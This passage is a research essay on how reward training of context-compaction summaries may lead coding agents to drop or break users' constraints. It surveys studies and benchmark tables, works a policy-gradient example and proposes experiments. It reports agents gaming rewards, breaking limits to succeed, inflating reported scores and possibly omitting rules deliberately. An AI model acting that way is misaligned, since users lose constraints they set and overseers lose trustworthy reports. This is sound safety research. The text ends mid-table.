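CompactionRL uses PPO instead of GRPO. With GRPO, the trainer has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and compaction makes attempts vary more in length. PPO needs only one attempt at a time. A token's advantage combines the reward with later changes in the critic's prediction, and gives less weight to changes that come much later.

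Splitting a run into segments creates a problem for this method. If the trainer places the final reward at the end of every segment, an early summary looks as if it came just before the tests ran. Li and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the advantage according to how much the agent wrote afterwards:

corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

N is the number of trained tokens in later segments. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × l), where l is the response length. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens, 15,000 of them after its first summary and 5,000 after its second. If l is the total length, γλ is 1 − 1/30,000, and the multiplier is 0.61 for the first summary and 0.85 for the second. If the last token of each summary has an advantage of +0.5 within its segment, the correction lowers it to +0.30 for the first summary and +0.42 for the second.

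The earliest summary therefore gets the least credit or blame, even though it is the first that can lose a rule from the start of the session. The correction still raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GLM-4.5-Air solved from 63.0% to 66.4%.

Li and colleagues also give every token equal weight, which FoldAct does not. Suppose a run has 9,000 tokens of ordinary work and a 1,000-token summary. If the trainer averaged within each segment and counted the two segments equally, each summary token would have nine times the weight of a work token. With equal token weights, the summary accounts for 10% of the total. Shao and colleagues consider that share too small, but when Li and colleagues dropped equal weighting, the score fell from 66.4% to 60.0%. The drop suggests that giving summaries more weight can do more harm than good, though it isn't a direct test of FoldAct's separate losses,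 because averaging by segment also gives more weight to runs with more compactions.

### What training the summary tokens adds

The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. For the fourth row, Li and colleagues trained the agent in runs with compaction but excluded the summary tokens from the update.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
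|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested without compaction | 47.3% | 14.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None, tested with compaction | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction, tested with it | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summary tokens untrained | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summary tokens trained | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The last two rows show the effect of training the summary tokens, which added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench it added 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three or four of the 200 tasks, which is similar to the variation between evaluation runs. Most of the improvement on SWE-bench came from training agents in runs with compaction, whether or not the reward was applied to the summaries.

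The third row is less encouraging for developers who add compaction after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Flash's SWE-bench score to 52.5% without compaction, but with compaction switched on, the score fell to 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5%. Air didn't have this problem.

Li and colleagues also trained Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. Tested with that window, it solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 22.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, both below CompactionRL's scores with an 80,000-token window and summaries. An agent can therefore succeed at these tasks without most of its history.

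### Longer summaries and better scores for fidelity

Reward training could cause summaries to lose constraints by making them shorter, but in CompactionRL, summaries grew longer over the course of training when Li and colleagues trained the summary tokens. When they didn't, summaries became shorter, as did the model's reasoning. The shorter summaries must be a side effect of training the model on other text, since no reward reached the summaries directly.

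A longer summary has more room for rules, but the extra space could go to file paths and error messages. Li and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5 score summaries from 79 of their SWE-bench Verified samples on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared CompactionRL with the model trained without compaction, and repeated each evaluation three times.

| What the judge scored | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
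|---|---|---|
| Requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the code and tests | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Earlier failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The judge scored constraints only together with requirements and acceptance criteria. That combined score rose by 0.33, the largest increase in the table. If training on the task reward had made the model worse at preserving every kind of user instruction, the score should have fallen.

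CompactionRL's results don't show whether it preserves side constraints. Each SWE-bench task is to fix a bug, and the task's requirements largely determine whether the fix passes the tests, so the reward favors summaries that include them. The combined score could rise even if the summaries lost more instructions such as "don't touch the configuration files". In Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, summaries retained feature requirements much better than process instructions or scope exclusions, and a single score for all of them would have hidden the difference.

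The comparison also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain, because the two models differ both in whether compaction took place during training and in whether the summaries were trained on the reward. A comparison with the version whose summary tokens were untrained would have been more informative. The overall improvement is only just distinguishable from zero, since the 95% interval for the difference in average score runs from 0.02 to 0.42.

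The share of low scores, from 0 to 2, fell from 22.2% to 11.9% with CompactionRL. Li and colleagues describe several faults in the weaker summaries. Some gave a wrong diagnosis of a failed test, and others described a temporary debugging change as the finished solution. Some declared the task complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. This last fault is the closest to a lost constraint, because the summary equates passing the tests with doing everything the user wanted.

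A summary can also include the right information but give a next step that conflicts with it. *AutoCompact* (2026) compares two summaries of the same coding task, one by a model trained only on examples and one by a model also trained with reinforcement learning. The first summary listed an unresolved syntax error, but its next step was to finish without further action, and the run failed because of that error. The second summary's next step was to check the changes before submitting them, and the run succeeded. Similarly, a summary might record a user's rule, "don't delete anything until I confirm", and then give "delete the remaining spam" as the next step. A test of retention would still count the rule as kept. Reinforcement learning may help with such contradictions when they cause a task to fail, as in the coding example, but deleting the spam before the user confirms might not count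 as failure.

### Trained compaction in production models

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, a post by Cassano and Rush that Cursor published in March 2026, gives the fullest public account of how a developer trains a commercial model to summarize. When the context of Cursor's Composer model reaches a fixed length, the harness prompts the model for a summary and lets it think first. The new context contains the summary and some stored information about the session, including the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Cassano and Rush don't list the user's messages among its contents.

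The final reward applies to every token the model wrote in the run, including the summaries. Cassano and Rush say this makes the model less likely to write summaries that lose critical information, but they describe no separate check on whether summaries preserve the user's instructions.

Composer is prompted with little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cursor compared them with the output of a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. That prompt produced contexts of more than 5,000 tokens. On Cursor's internal coding benchmark, training halved the error caused by compaction, whether compaction started at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

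These summaries are short, while CompactionRL's became longer, so outcome rewards don't seem to consistently lengthen or shorten summaries. The two comparisons also differ, since Li and colleagues followed one model's summaries through training, whereas Cassano and Rush compared a trained model with a long prompt. A prompt with a section for constraints tells the model to look for them, even when they don't affect success. Composer has to learn what to include, and the reward as described teaches this only through the outcome of the task.

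The post includes one full summary, from a task to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, with sections on the goal, the work done, errors, remaining problems and file locations. The user had asked it to use a particular source file, and the summary includes that request in the goal. The summary has no section for rules, but the quoted part of the task contains hardly any. According to the summary, Composer had also rewritten parts of the simulator the user supplied. The quoted instructions don't forbid this, though a user who expected the simulator to stay the same might have objected.

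Cursor's training tasks may include more rules than this example does. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor says it tries to make training resemble real users' problems as closely as possible. Real users state constraints, but for the agent to learn to keep them in its summaries, the reward would also have to depend on obeying them.

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the reward for Composer 2.5 covered brevity and elegance in the model's output as well as success. If that preference for brevity applied to summaries, it would directly reward shortening them, but the article doesn't say whether it did. Cursor also added feedback at the point where a mistake occurs. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a bad tool call. The trainer inserts a reminder of the available tools and uses it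 to correct the model's probabilities at that point. Similar feedback on a summary that dropped a rule would be much more precise than a reward at the end of the run, but the example concerns tools, not instructions.

OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction. Outsiders can't easily check how this training affected users' rules, because the compacted item that OpenAI's API returns is encrypted. GPT-5.3-Codex, a later Codex model, dropped more rules than the other two models in Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs. Those runs don't establish whether compaction training was the cause, because they used OpenCode and its summarization prompt instead of OpenAI's own compaction, and there was no version of the model without such training to compare it with.

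Li and colleagues report that Z.ai used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They don't give separate results for its summaries or describe a check on whether those summaries keep users' instructions. The experiments on the two smaller models are therefore the best available guide to what this training rewards.

The table compares the methods whose designs specify what stays in the context. For CompactionRL, it follows the formula for the rebuilt context.

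| Method | Text kept outside the summary | Summary tokens trained? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO | Original prompt | Yes | 1 for a correct final result, otherwise 0 |
| FoldAct | Original question | Yes, with a separate loss | Task result for actions; for summaries, +0.2 if the task succeeds and −0.2 if there was nothing to summarize |
| Context-Folding | Main thread | Yes, as part of the branch | Task result, plus a process reward for branching and returning |
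| CompactionRL, also used for GLM-5.2 | System prompt and last two turns | Yes | Correctness of the final result |
| Cursor's Composer | Plan, remaining tasks and other session information | Yes | Final reward; for Composer 2.5, also brevity and elegance |

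## Does task reward teach an agent to drop constraints?

As published, none of these rewards directly measures whether a summary keeps a user's side constraints. The argument that such training makes the loss of constraints worse has five steps:

1. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks changes what it writes in its summaries.
2. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys the constraint.
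3. Keeping the constraint has a cost, because it takes up space in the summary or because obeying it makes the task harder.
4. Training therefore leaves retention to chance or pushes it down.
5. The agent summarizes in the same way when people use it for real work.

Separate experiments provide some evidence on each step of the argument, but nobody seems to have tested the whole argument directly. The answer also depends on how much harder the constraint makes the task. A ban on internet access can make a task much harder, while a request for metric units usually doesn't.

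### How much reward changes a summary

Reward clearly affects the general form of summaries. In CompactionRL, summaries grew longer when the reward was applied to the summary tokens and shorter when it wasn't. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) found even larger differences when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B in four ways with the same summarization prompt.

One version learned from the task reward alone, while the others also learned from a measure of how much compaction changed the agent's behaviour. After each compaction, the trainer computes the agent's next-token probabilities twice, once given the summary and once given the full history, and adds up the differences. It can use the total to reward summaries that cause little change, and it can also train the agent to act later on more as it would have with its full history. The table shows the results on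 search questions and software repair, with average summary lengths, probably in tokens.

| Training signal | Search, correct | Search, summary length | Repair, solved | Repair, summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 1,146 | 46.8% | 966 |
| Task reward, plus reward for summaries | 56.7% | 1,788 | 47.9% | 917 |
| Task reward, plus training of later actions | 60.3% | 468 | 47.1% | 557 |
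| All three | 62.8% | 709 | 51.1% | 1,003 |

The longest search summaries were nearly four times as long as the shortest, but changing a summary's length is much cruder than removing one particular sentence. Jiang and colleagues describe the task reward as an indirect and noisy signal for summaries, because a summary's effect depends on every later action and often on further compactions. Every token in a summary also gets the same credit, including those of a rule that might take up only 15 tokens out of 1,000.

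Training added the instruction to call "done" to SUPO's summary, but the agent couldn't score without it. If a rule had a smaller effect on success, it would take many more runs to detect that effect.

### Rules that don't affect the score

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied rules that don't affect whether a task counts as solved. Their agents did system administration and customer service under rules such as "check a precondition before acting" and "don't repeat a request that someone has just refused". Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each violation, credit for the compliant action, and a few demonstrations reduced violations almost to zero, and success remained high.

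They also tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line and can damage a file system. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The success rate was low either way, at 12% with the outcome reward alone and 10% with the penalty, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

In the simpler tasks, episodes without violations seem to have been rare from the start of training. The outcome reward failed to teach the rules, but this isn't evidence that it made compliance worse.

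Some developers do make the reward depend on rules. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, more than half of agent tasks earn no reward without explicit training in instruction following, because the model breaks a rule in the system message before the trainer evaluates any code. Such a reward strongly favors obeying the rules. It may do little to teach the model to keep them in its summaries, though, because harnesses usually protect the system prompt, so the summary doesn't need to repeat it.

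### What it costs to keep a rule

The instruction "Don't delete anything until I confirm" takes about ten tokens, or 1% of a 1,000-token summary, so space is a serious problem only where the harness sets a tight limit, as MemAgent does. CompactionRL lets the model write up to 10,240 tokens in one response, so its summaries have plenty of room for such an instruction.

Obeying constraints can make a model less accurate. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a test that attaches one to three constraints to each maths problem. Adding them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 71% to 64%, and most of the other models lost accuracy too. Repeating the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the share of problems on which it obeyed all of them from 44% to 59%, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 64%.

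*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in agents that learned from automatic checks of their compliance. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the score for useful work also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%. One part of the method improved both measures when used alone, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

At the extreme, a rule can make success impossible. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on three tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule. When the user didn't question them, the agents broke the rule in 54% of runs.

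Other rules help the agent do its task. An agent that remembers "run the tests before you commit" will probably catch more of its own bugs, and an outcome reward then favours summaries that keep the rule. Keeping a rule can thus lower the reward, leave it unchanged or raise it, and the effect of training should vary accordingly.

### Drift, crowding out and selection for omission

Training could reduce retention in three different ways.

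When a rule has no effect on the reward, the model's tendency to keep it in summaries can still drift. Each successful run reinforces its summaries as written, whether they include the rule or omit it. These effects should cancel out over many runs, but training is finite, so retention can rise or fall by chance. Once the model always omits the rule, its attempts no longer differ in that respect, so the reward can't teach it to include the rule again. Trainers can limit drift with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but CompactionRL sets that penalty to zero.

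Crowding out happens when useful facts displace the rule in a summary. The reward reinforces including details that help the agent continue, such as file paths, error messages and next steps. A model that learns to fill its summaries with these may stop including rules, even harmless ones. This can happen when there are still enough tokens for the rules, because the model may learn a summary template that leaves them out.

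Task reward favors summaries that omit rules when those rules make the task harder. If an agent is free to break a rule once its summary has dropped it, and breaking the rule leads to success more often, then runs that lost the rule will score higher on average. Training then makes the summaries from those runs more probable. This can happen without the agent planning it or being aware of it.

| Mechanism | Rules at risk | Expected change in retention | What should prevent it |
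|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rules that don't affect the score | Up in some training runs, down in others | Any reward for keeping the rule |
| Crowding out | Rules the agent doesn't need in order to finish | Down, especially when summaries are short | More space, or a fixed place for rules |
| Selection for omission | Rules that make success harder | Down, however much space there is | A penalty for violations |

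### A worked example

Suppose an agent's summary keeps a rule with probability p = 0.5. The agent succeeds in 50% of runs when it obeys the rule and in 70% when it breaks the rule (both rates are invented). It never breaks the rule if the summary keeps it, but breaks it 38% of the time if the summary drops it, which is the rate Chen found for dropped rules.

The expected reward is then

Q_keep = 0.5

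Q_drop = 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.576

To see how training changes p, write it in terms of a logit z, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A higher z means that the model is more likely to keep the rule. The policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

push on z = p(1 − p)(Q_keep − Q_drop) = 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.576) = −0.019

The push is negative, so training makes the model less likely to keep the rule. Changing the assumptions changes its size and sign.

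| Assumption | Q_keep | Q_drop | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule helps and has no penalty | 0.500 | 0.576 | −0.019 |
| Every run with a violation scores zero | 0.500 | 0.310 | +0.048 |
| Obeying costs nothing and violations have no penalty | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| As above, but the rule displaces a fact worth 6 points of success | 0.440 | 0.500 | −0.015 |

The first row shows selection for omission, the second shows what happens when graders check the rule, the third shows drift and the fourth shows crowding out. Graders don't have to catch every violation to make obeying the rule score higher on average. If they catch a share c of violations and score those runs zero, a run that breaks the rule has an expected score of 0.7 × (1 − c). This falls below the 0.5 for obeying once c exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29%.

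A push of −0.019 adds up over many updates. If each update moved z by exactly the push, 100 updates would lower retention from 50% to less than 20%. In the graded case, they would raise it to more than 90%. Real updates change billions of weights at once, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict its speed.

The factor p(1 − p) also weakens the push when the model already keeps the rule nearly all the time. At p = 0.95, the push is about a fifth as strong as at p = 0.5, so a model that starts out with good retention has some protection, at least at first.

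The push depends heavily on how often agents break a dropped rule. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed a boundary in 87% of 100 runs when the compacted context omitted their constraints, and in none of 100 when it kept them. With those rates, the push in the first row would be −0.044. The 87% is high, though, because the researchers chose domains in which violations were common. Agents also sometimes break kept rules, as the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues showed. If the agent in the example broke them 10% of the time rather than never, the push would shrink to −0.014.

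Training can also select for omitting a rule only if the rule comes up reasonably often. The gap between success rates of 50% and 57.6% would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 runs of each kind. Li and colleagues used about 11,000 runs to train GLM-4.5-Air. That would be enough to clearly show the effect of a rule that lowers success and comes up in every task, but a rule that came up in 1% of tasks would appear in only about 110 runs, and chance could easily outweigh its effect.

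### Outcome reward and instruction following

The example holds the agent's behaviour fixed and varies only the summary. In practice, the same reward also trains the agent's later actions, and can teach it to break a rule that is still in its context.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent can complete within the rules but that give more reward if it breaks them. In one, the agent completes jobs by computing locally and by calling an external service, up to a fixed limit. Calls over the limit still work and produce more output. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture of tasks, only a quarter of which had such a conflict between rules and reward. After 128 updates, the agent gained reward by exceeding the limit in 97.9% of attempts, although its instructions stated the limit every time.

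In a second kind of task, the agent has to repair software and publish evidence that the repair works. Training raised the reported score while the repairs got worse. The trained model also committed violations in some tasks where the untrained model had committed none.

These results support the idea that reward favours breaking rules that lower reward, but they complicate the prediction about summaries. Once an agent breaks a rule whether or not its summary states it, omitting the rule brings no extra reward, so Q_keep equals Q_drop and training no longer favours omission. Reward training could therefore make agents much less compliant without making their summaries any worse, and a study that measured only retention would not detect the change.

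Shen made sure that violations increased the reward. It is unknown how often they do so in ordinary training tasks, and the evidence that task reward teaches models to drop constraints is much weaker for rules that only specify the form of an answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* compares four Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on maths with an outcome reward. The share of its 420 problems on which the model obeyed every constraint fell in all four. It fell from 16.0% to 10.5% in the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. In the others it fell by 0.5 to 1.9 points, or two to eight problems, which could be chance.

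The reward may not be the main cause of these declines. Supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, with no reward, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance even further, to 7.9%. Response length seems to matter too. Further training of another model raised compliance from 17.1% to 19.1% when responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, but the same reward with an 8,000-token limit lowered it to 14.3%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which tested 15 models, also found that explicit reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, perhaps because it draws attention away from the instructions. An outcome reward that encourages longer reasoning could therefore weaken instruction following as a side effect.

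Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* that, after maths training, Qwen3-8B-Base followed the instructions in IFEval, a standard test, 6.5 percentage points more often on average. But the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. On prompts it had sometimes got right, the model tended to become either always right or always wrong. The same pattern appeared in a second model and on a second test, although each result comes from a single training run.

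If the same is true of retention, average retention could improve while some kinds of rule disappear from summaries. Rewarding the model later for keeping those rules would then work poorly, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when p, the probability that a summary keeps the rule, is close to zero.

Models get better at following instructions when they are rewarded for it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.1% on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, after reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can verify. Later training on human preferences hardly changed the score. According to the Laguna report, however, reinforcement learning tends to make models forget system-prompt rules unless they are also explicitly trained to follow them. The difference may be due to what was rewarded, since Nemotron's later stage rewarded answers that a preference model rated highly, while Laguna's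 agents were learning to finish coding tasks.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three OLMo 3 models before and after training with a reward for obeying constraints. All three obeyed more constraints afterwards, but the quality of their answers, which the reward ignored, fell. An agent rewarded only for task success may similarly get worse at following the user's constraints, because its reward ignores them.

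### From training to everyday use

In Shen's experiments, both the violations and the compliance that agents learned from reward carried over to tasks and scenarios they hadn't trained on. One agent was trained with a penalty for breaking resource limits. On 32 new tasks with a different kind of rule, about keeping evidence up to date, it finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for an agent trained on the task reward alone.

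A summarizing habit may do more harm after training than during it. SUPO and RECAP both keep the task instruction outside the summary, so an agent could learn to leave its rules out of the summary and still obey them. In a harness where the summary replaces the user's first message, the agent would then lose the rules. This could happen even if following the rules didn't lower reward and the agent never broke them in training, which makes it one of the more plausible ways for compaction training to do damage.

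Deployment also differs from training in ways that should help preserve constraints. In production, developers often prompt models to include the user's constraints, though models can still omit them. Developers also usually combine several kinds of training.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning can't distinguish an agent that always complies from one that complies only when it expects to be scored, because both earn the same reward in training. If so, even a model graded on following rules during training might keep those rules in its summaries only when a session resembles the graded ones.

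### Deliberate omission

Selection for omission would occur even if the agent didn't know it was leaving anything out. The claim that a model recognizes a rule as an obstacle and omits it to avoid obeying it later goes further.

Salle and colleagues come closest to proposing that task reward teaches an agent to drop constraints. They suggest that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. They don't test this, and forgetting would explain the same omissions, since a model that has stopped following a rule may also fail to recall it when it writes the summary.

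Researchers could distinguish forgetting from deliberate omission by copying the session shortly before compaction and asking the model in the copy to list its rules. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting the summary. If the model lists a rule in the copy but leaves it out of the summary, it hadn't forgotten the rule. If models omit rules deliberately, they should also drop rules that block their current plan more often than similar rules that don't.

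Before each summary, CompactionRL prompts the model to write a brief analysis of what to preserve, and these analyses are another source of evidence. If the model wrote that a rule should be dropped because it hinders the task, that would be strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a statement would prove little, because models don't always write down what influences them.

### Evidence against a general decline

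Models not known to have been trained in compaction also lose constraints, so such training isn't needed to explain the losses measured so far. It could still add to them, because rewarding task completion would, if anything, strengthen a summarizer's tendency to record only what it needs to continue.

CompactionRL's summaries were longer and scored higher on a combined measure of requirements and constraints. This is evidence against a general collapse in retention, but only weak evidence about whether agents keep side constraints that make the task harder to complete.

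Newer models don't seem to be getting steadily worse either. GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex in the ProgramBench runs. Salle and colleagues suggest that some models may handle compaction better because they write better summaries, or because models with million-token windows may have been trained more on continuing from a summary. If task reward always eroded retention, more training with compaction should have made models drop more rules. But we can't settle the question by comparing three models that differ in many other ways.

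There is therefore good reason to expect training to select for omitting a rule when the rule makes success harder, goes unchecked and comes up often in training. The published compaction methods mostly train on search questions and bug fixes, which contain few such rules. With those methods, the more likely dangers are crowding out, drift and a learned habit of not repeating the prompt, which the harness always preserves during training. Rules that make success harder may be more common in a company's own training, where the tasks are closer to real users' requests.

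### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment would train two copies of one model on long tasks with compaction, using an outcome reward. For one copy, the training update would include the summary tokens. For the other, it would leave them out, as Li and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. The harness would have to remove the user's messages at each compaction and leave them out of the request for a summary. Otherwise the agent could obey a rule that its summaries had lost, or copy the rule back from the request.

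Each task would include one side constraint, and each training run would use one of three conditions:

- Neutral: the rule has no effect on success, such as a request for metric units.
- Costly: the rule makes success harder, such as a ban on internet access when the documentation is online.
- Graded: the rule is the same as in the costly condition, but any violation scores zero.

If the rule were worded the same way in the costly and graded conditions, only the reward would differ. The researchers would first need to confirm that breaking the rule in the costly condition raises the success rate.

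Researchers would then measure retention in the original model and at several checkpoints, perhaps after every 25 updates. Each checkpoint would summarize the same held-out histories, so that changes in how the agent works couldn't affect what it had to summarize. Detecting a fall in retention from 50% to 40% with 80% power would take nearly 400 independent summaries per model. Researchers should also measure compliance with the rule present in the summary and with it removed, in case the agent learns to ignore rules that its summaries still contain.

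The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Neutral rule | Costly rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Varies between training runs | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Crowding out | Falls when summary tokens are trained | Falls when summary tokens are trained | Falls less, or rises |
| Selection for omission | No consistent change | Falls when summary tokens are trained | Rises |
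| A side effect of reinforcement learning in general | Falls in both versions | Falls in both versions | May fall in both versions |

Each condition would need several training runs, because drift in a single run can look like a real effect. With two versions, three conditions and three repeats, the experiment would take 18 runs. CompactionRL's training of GLM-4.7-Flash took 960 GPU-hours, so 18 runs of that size would take about 17,300. Training a 4-billion-parameter model like the one Jiang and colleagues used should take considerably fewer GPU-hours, although the result might not hold for larger models.

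The researchers could test whether the agent still drops constraints outside training by running the final checkpoints in an ordinary coding harness, with a production summarization prompt and rules that never appeared in training. If retention of the rules fell with the training prompt but not with a prompt that has a heading for constraints, developers could avoid the problem by changing the prompt. If it fell with both, they would have to change the training or keep the rules outside the summary.

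## Stop conditions, approval requirements and runs cut off by limits

Rules that require an agent to stop or wait conflict most with a task reward. A ban on internet access makes a task harder, but an agent that stops after five failures, or waits for an answer that never comes, may not finish at all. How the trainer scores unfinished runs partly determines what the agent learns from this. Most unfinished runs in training end because they reach a technical limit, not because of a user's instructions.

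### How a training run ends

An agent can end a run itself by submitting an answer, right or wrong. Otherwise the harness ends it, usually because the agent has run out of steps, time or context space. If a single command times out, the harness may return an error and let the agent continue.

Lu and colleagues limited SUPO's agents to 100 steps, and to seven summaries in the programming puzzles and two in the search tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal and gave it an hour for each task. The methods handle runs that reach their limits differently.

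| Method | Limit on a run | What a cut-off run receives |
|---|---|---|
| ReSum | Number of tool calls | Counts as a failure, which scores 0 |
| SUPO | Number of steps and of summaries | No score-based update, because the trainer leaves it out |
| CompactionRL | Three compactions | A score for correctness, with no separate rule for cut-off runs |
| T1 | One hour | 0.05 for each check that the work passes |

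Under CompactionRL's rule, an agent cut off just after making a correct fix might still score 1, because tests can run on whatever code exists when the harness ends the run. Li and colleagues don't say whether it would.

### What the agent learns from being cut off

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Two are right, three are wrong, and three run out of steps. If cut-off runs score 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six attempts gets −0.58. The agent then has a reason to answer before the limit, even by guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than running out of steps. The −0.58 also applies to every summary in the cut-off runs, including good ones.

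SUPO avoids this by multiplying the contribution of cut-off runs by zero. They still count towards the group average, so the right and wrong answers keep their advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Training therefore discourages wrong answers but neither discourages nor reinforces runs that reach the step limit without answering, so an agent gains little by stalling.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the exclusion by training SUPO without it. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.3% on the puzzles and from 53% to 44% on the search tasks, where tool calls per question also fell from 19.2 to 10.7. More runs finished within a single context window, and success among the runs that did summarize fell to zero during training. The search comparison is slightly unfair, because they trained the version without the exclusion for three passes through the data instead of five. The direction is still what one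 would expect, because long runs hit limits more often, so an agent penalized for hitting them learns to avoid long runs and therefore summarizes less.

T1's reward is the number of passed checks divided by 20. If the hour runs out when seven checks pass, the agent gets 0.35, the same as if it had chosen to stop there. It therefore has a reason to complete parts of the task early, and to keep working as long as another check seems within reach. On one benchmark, the trained model used an average of 94.4 turns per task, compared with 31.5 for the model Yang and colleagues started from. On six tasks it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time. Yang and colleagues concluded that more turns would not help without better decisions, including about when to stop.

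The scheduler in T1 also cancels the slowest runs, regardless of the agent's work. It starts 560 runs at a time and trains only on the first 512 to finish. The slowest runs tend to be on the hardest tasks, and those near their time limit have often been slowed by repeated compaction. The trainer therefore discards some of the runs in which summaries have had the most chances to lose a rule. Even a reward for obeying the user's constraints would have no effect on cancelled runs.

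An agent learns something about budgets from all these rules, but we can infer little from them about how it would respond to a person who told it to stop, because no person is involved. The harness ends the run, and the agent can avoid that only by finishing sooner.

### A full context becomes a point of continuation

Compaction lets an agent continue a run that would otherwise end when its context filled up. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running the same search agent with and without compaction on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. With a 32,000-token window, the agent answered 27.7% of questions when a full context ended the run and 34.5% when it could continue from a summary. With a 128,000-token window, which fewer runs would fill, the figures were 42.2% and 44.5%.

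Li and colleagues varied how many times their trained GLM-4.5-Air was allowed to compact its context. It solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with no compactions, 65.3% with one and 66.4% with up to three. Most of the benefit thus came from letting the model continue after its context first filled up.

If the reward also trains the summaries, the agent gets credit for writing text that lets it continue past the point where the run would previously have ended. Learning to get past an interruption in this way isn't evidence that the agent would resist being stopped by a person. The harness, not the agent, controls whether the run continues, and continuing overrides nobody's wishes, since a summary that helps an agent finish a bug fix, for example, does what the user wants.

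Showing that an agent resists being stopped would require runs in which someone asks it to stop. Researchers could take copies of a model from before and after compaction training, send each one "stop now" at a random point in a run, and count the actions it takes afterwards. They would need to confirm that the message reached the model, which is uncertain in Summer Yue's case. They would also need to send the message both before and after a compaction to rule out ordinary forgetting.

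A milder concern is that the agent may learn a habit of continuing after compaction. CompactionRL's harness tells the agent to continue after every summary, so the agent sees many compactions followed by more work and probably none followed by a pause. If a user had said "stop there for today" and the summary recorded it, the agent would read that request next to an instruction to continue. I expect training to make the agent more likely to continue in that situation, but this is a guess.

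### Stop conditions that need a running count

An agent can follow the instruction "Wait for my approval before you delete anything" as long as the instruction is in its context. To follow "Stop after five failed attempts", the agent also needs to know how many attempts have failed, and a summary can keep the instruction but lose that count.

Suppose a user gives that instruction to an agent that is trying to deploy a website. The agent fails four times, and then its context fills up. The summary keeps the instruction to stop after five failed attempts but omits the four failures so far. The agent starts counting from zero and fails four more times before the next compaction, which loses the count again. It then fails five more times and stops, after 13 failed attempts in total.

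The total is the limit plus every failure that the agent has forgotten:

5 + 4 + 4 = 13

A third compaction at the same point would bring the total to 17 attempts. If only four attempts ever fit between compactions, the agent never counts to five, so it never stops under this rule. A retention test would still find the rule in every summary, and the agent would have obeyed it by its own count.

What happens when only the sentence survives depends on the kind of stop condition.

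| Instruction | What else the agent needs to know | If only the sentence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for my approval before deleting | Whether the user has already approved | It asks again |
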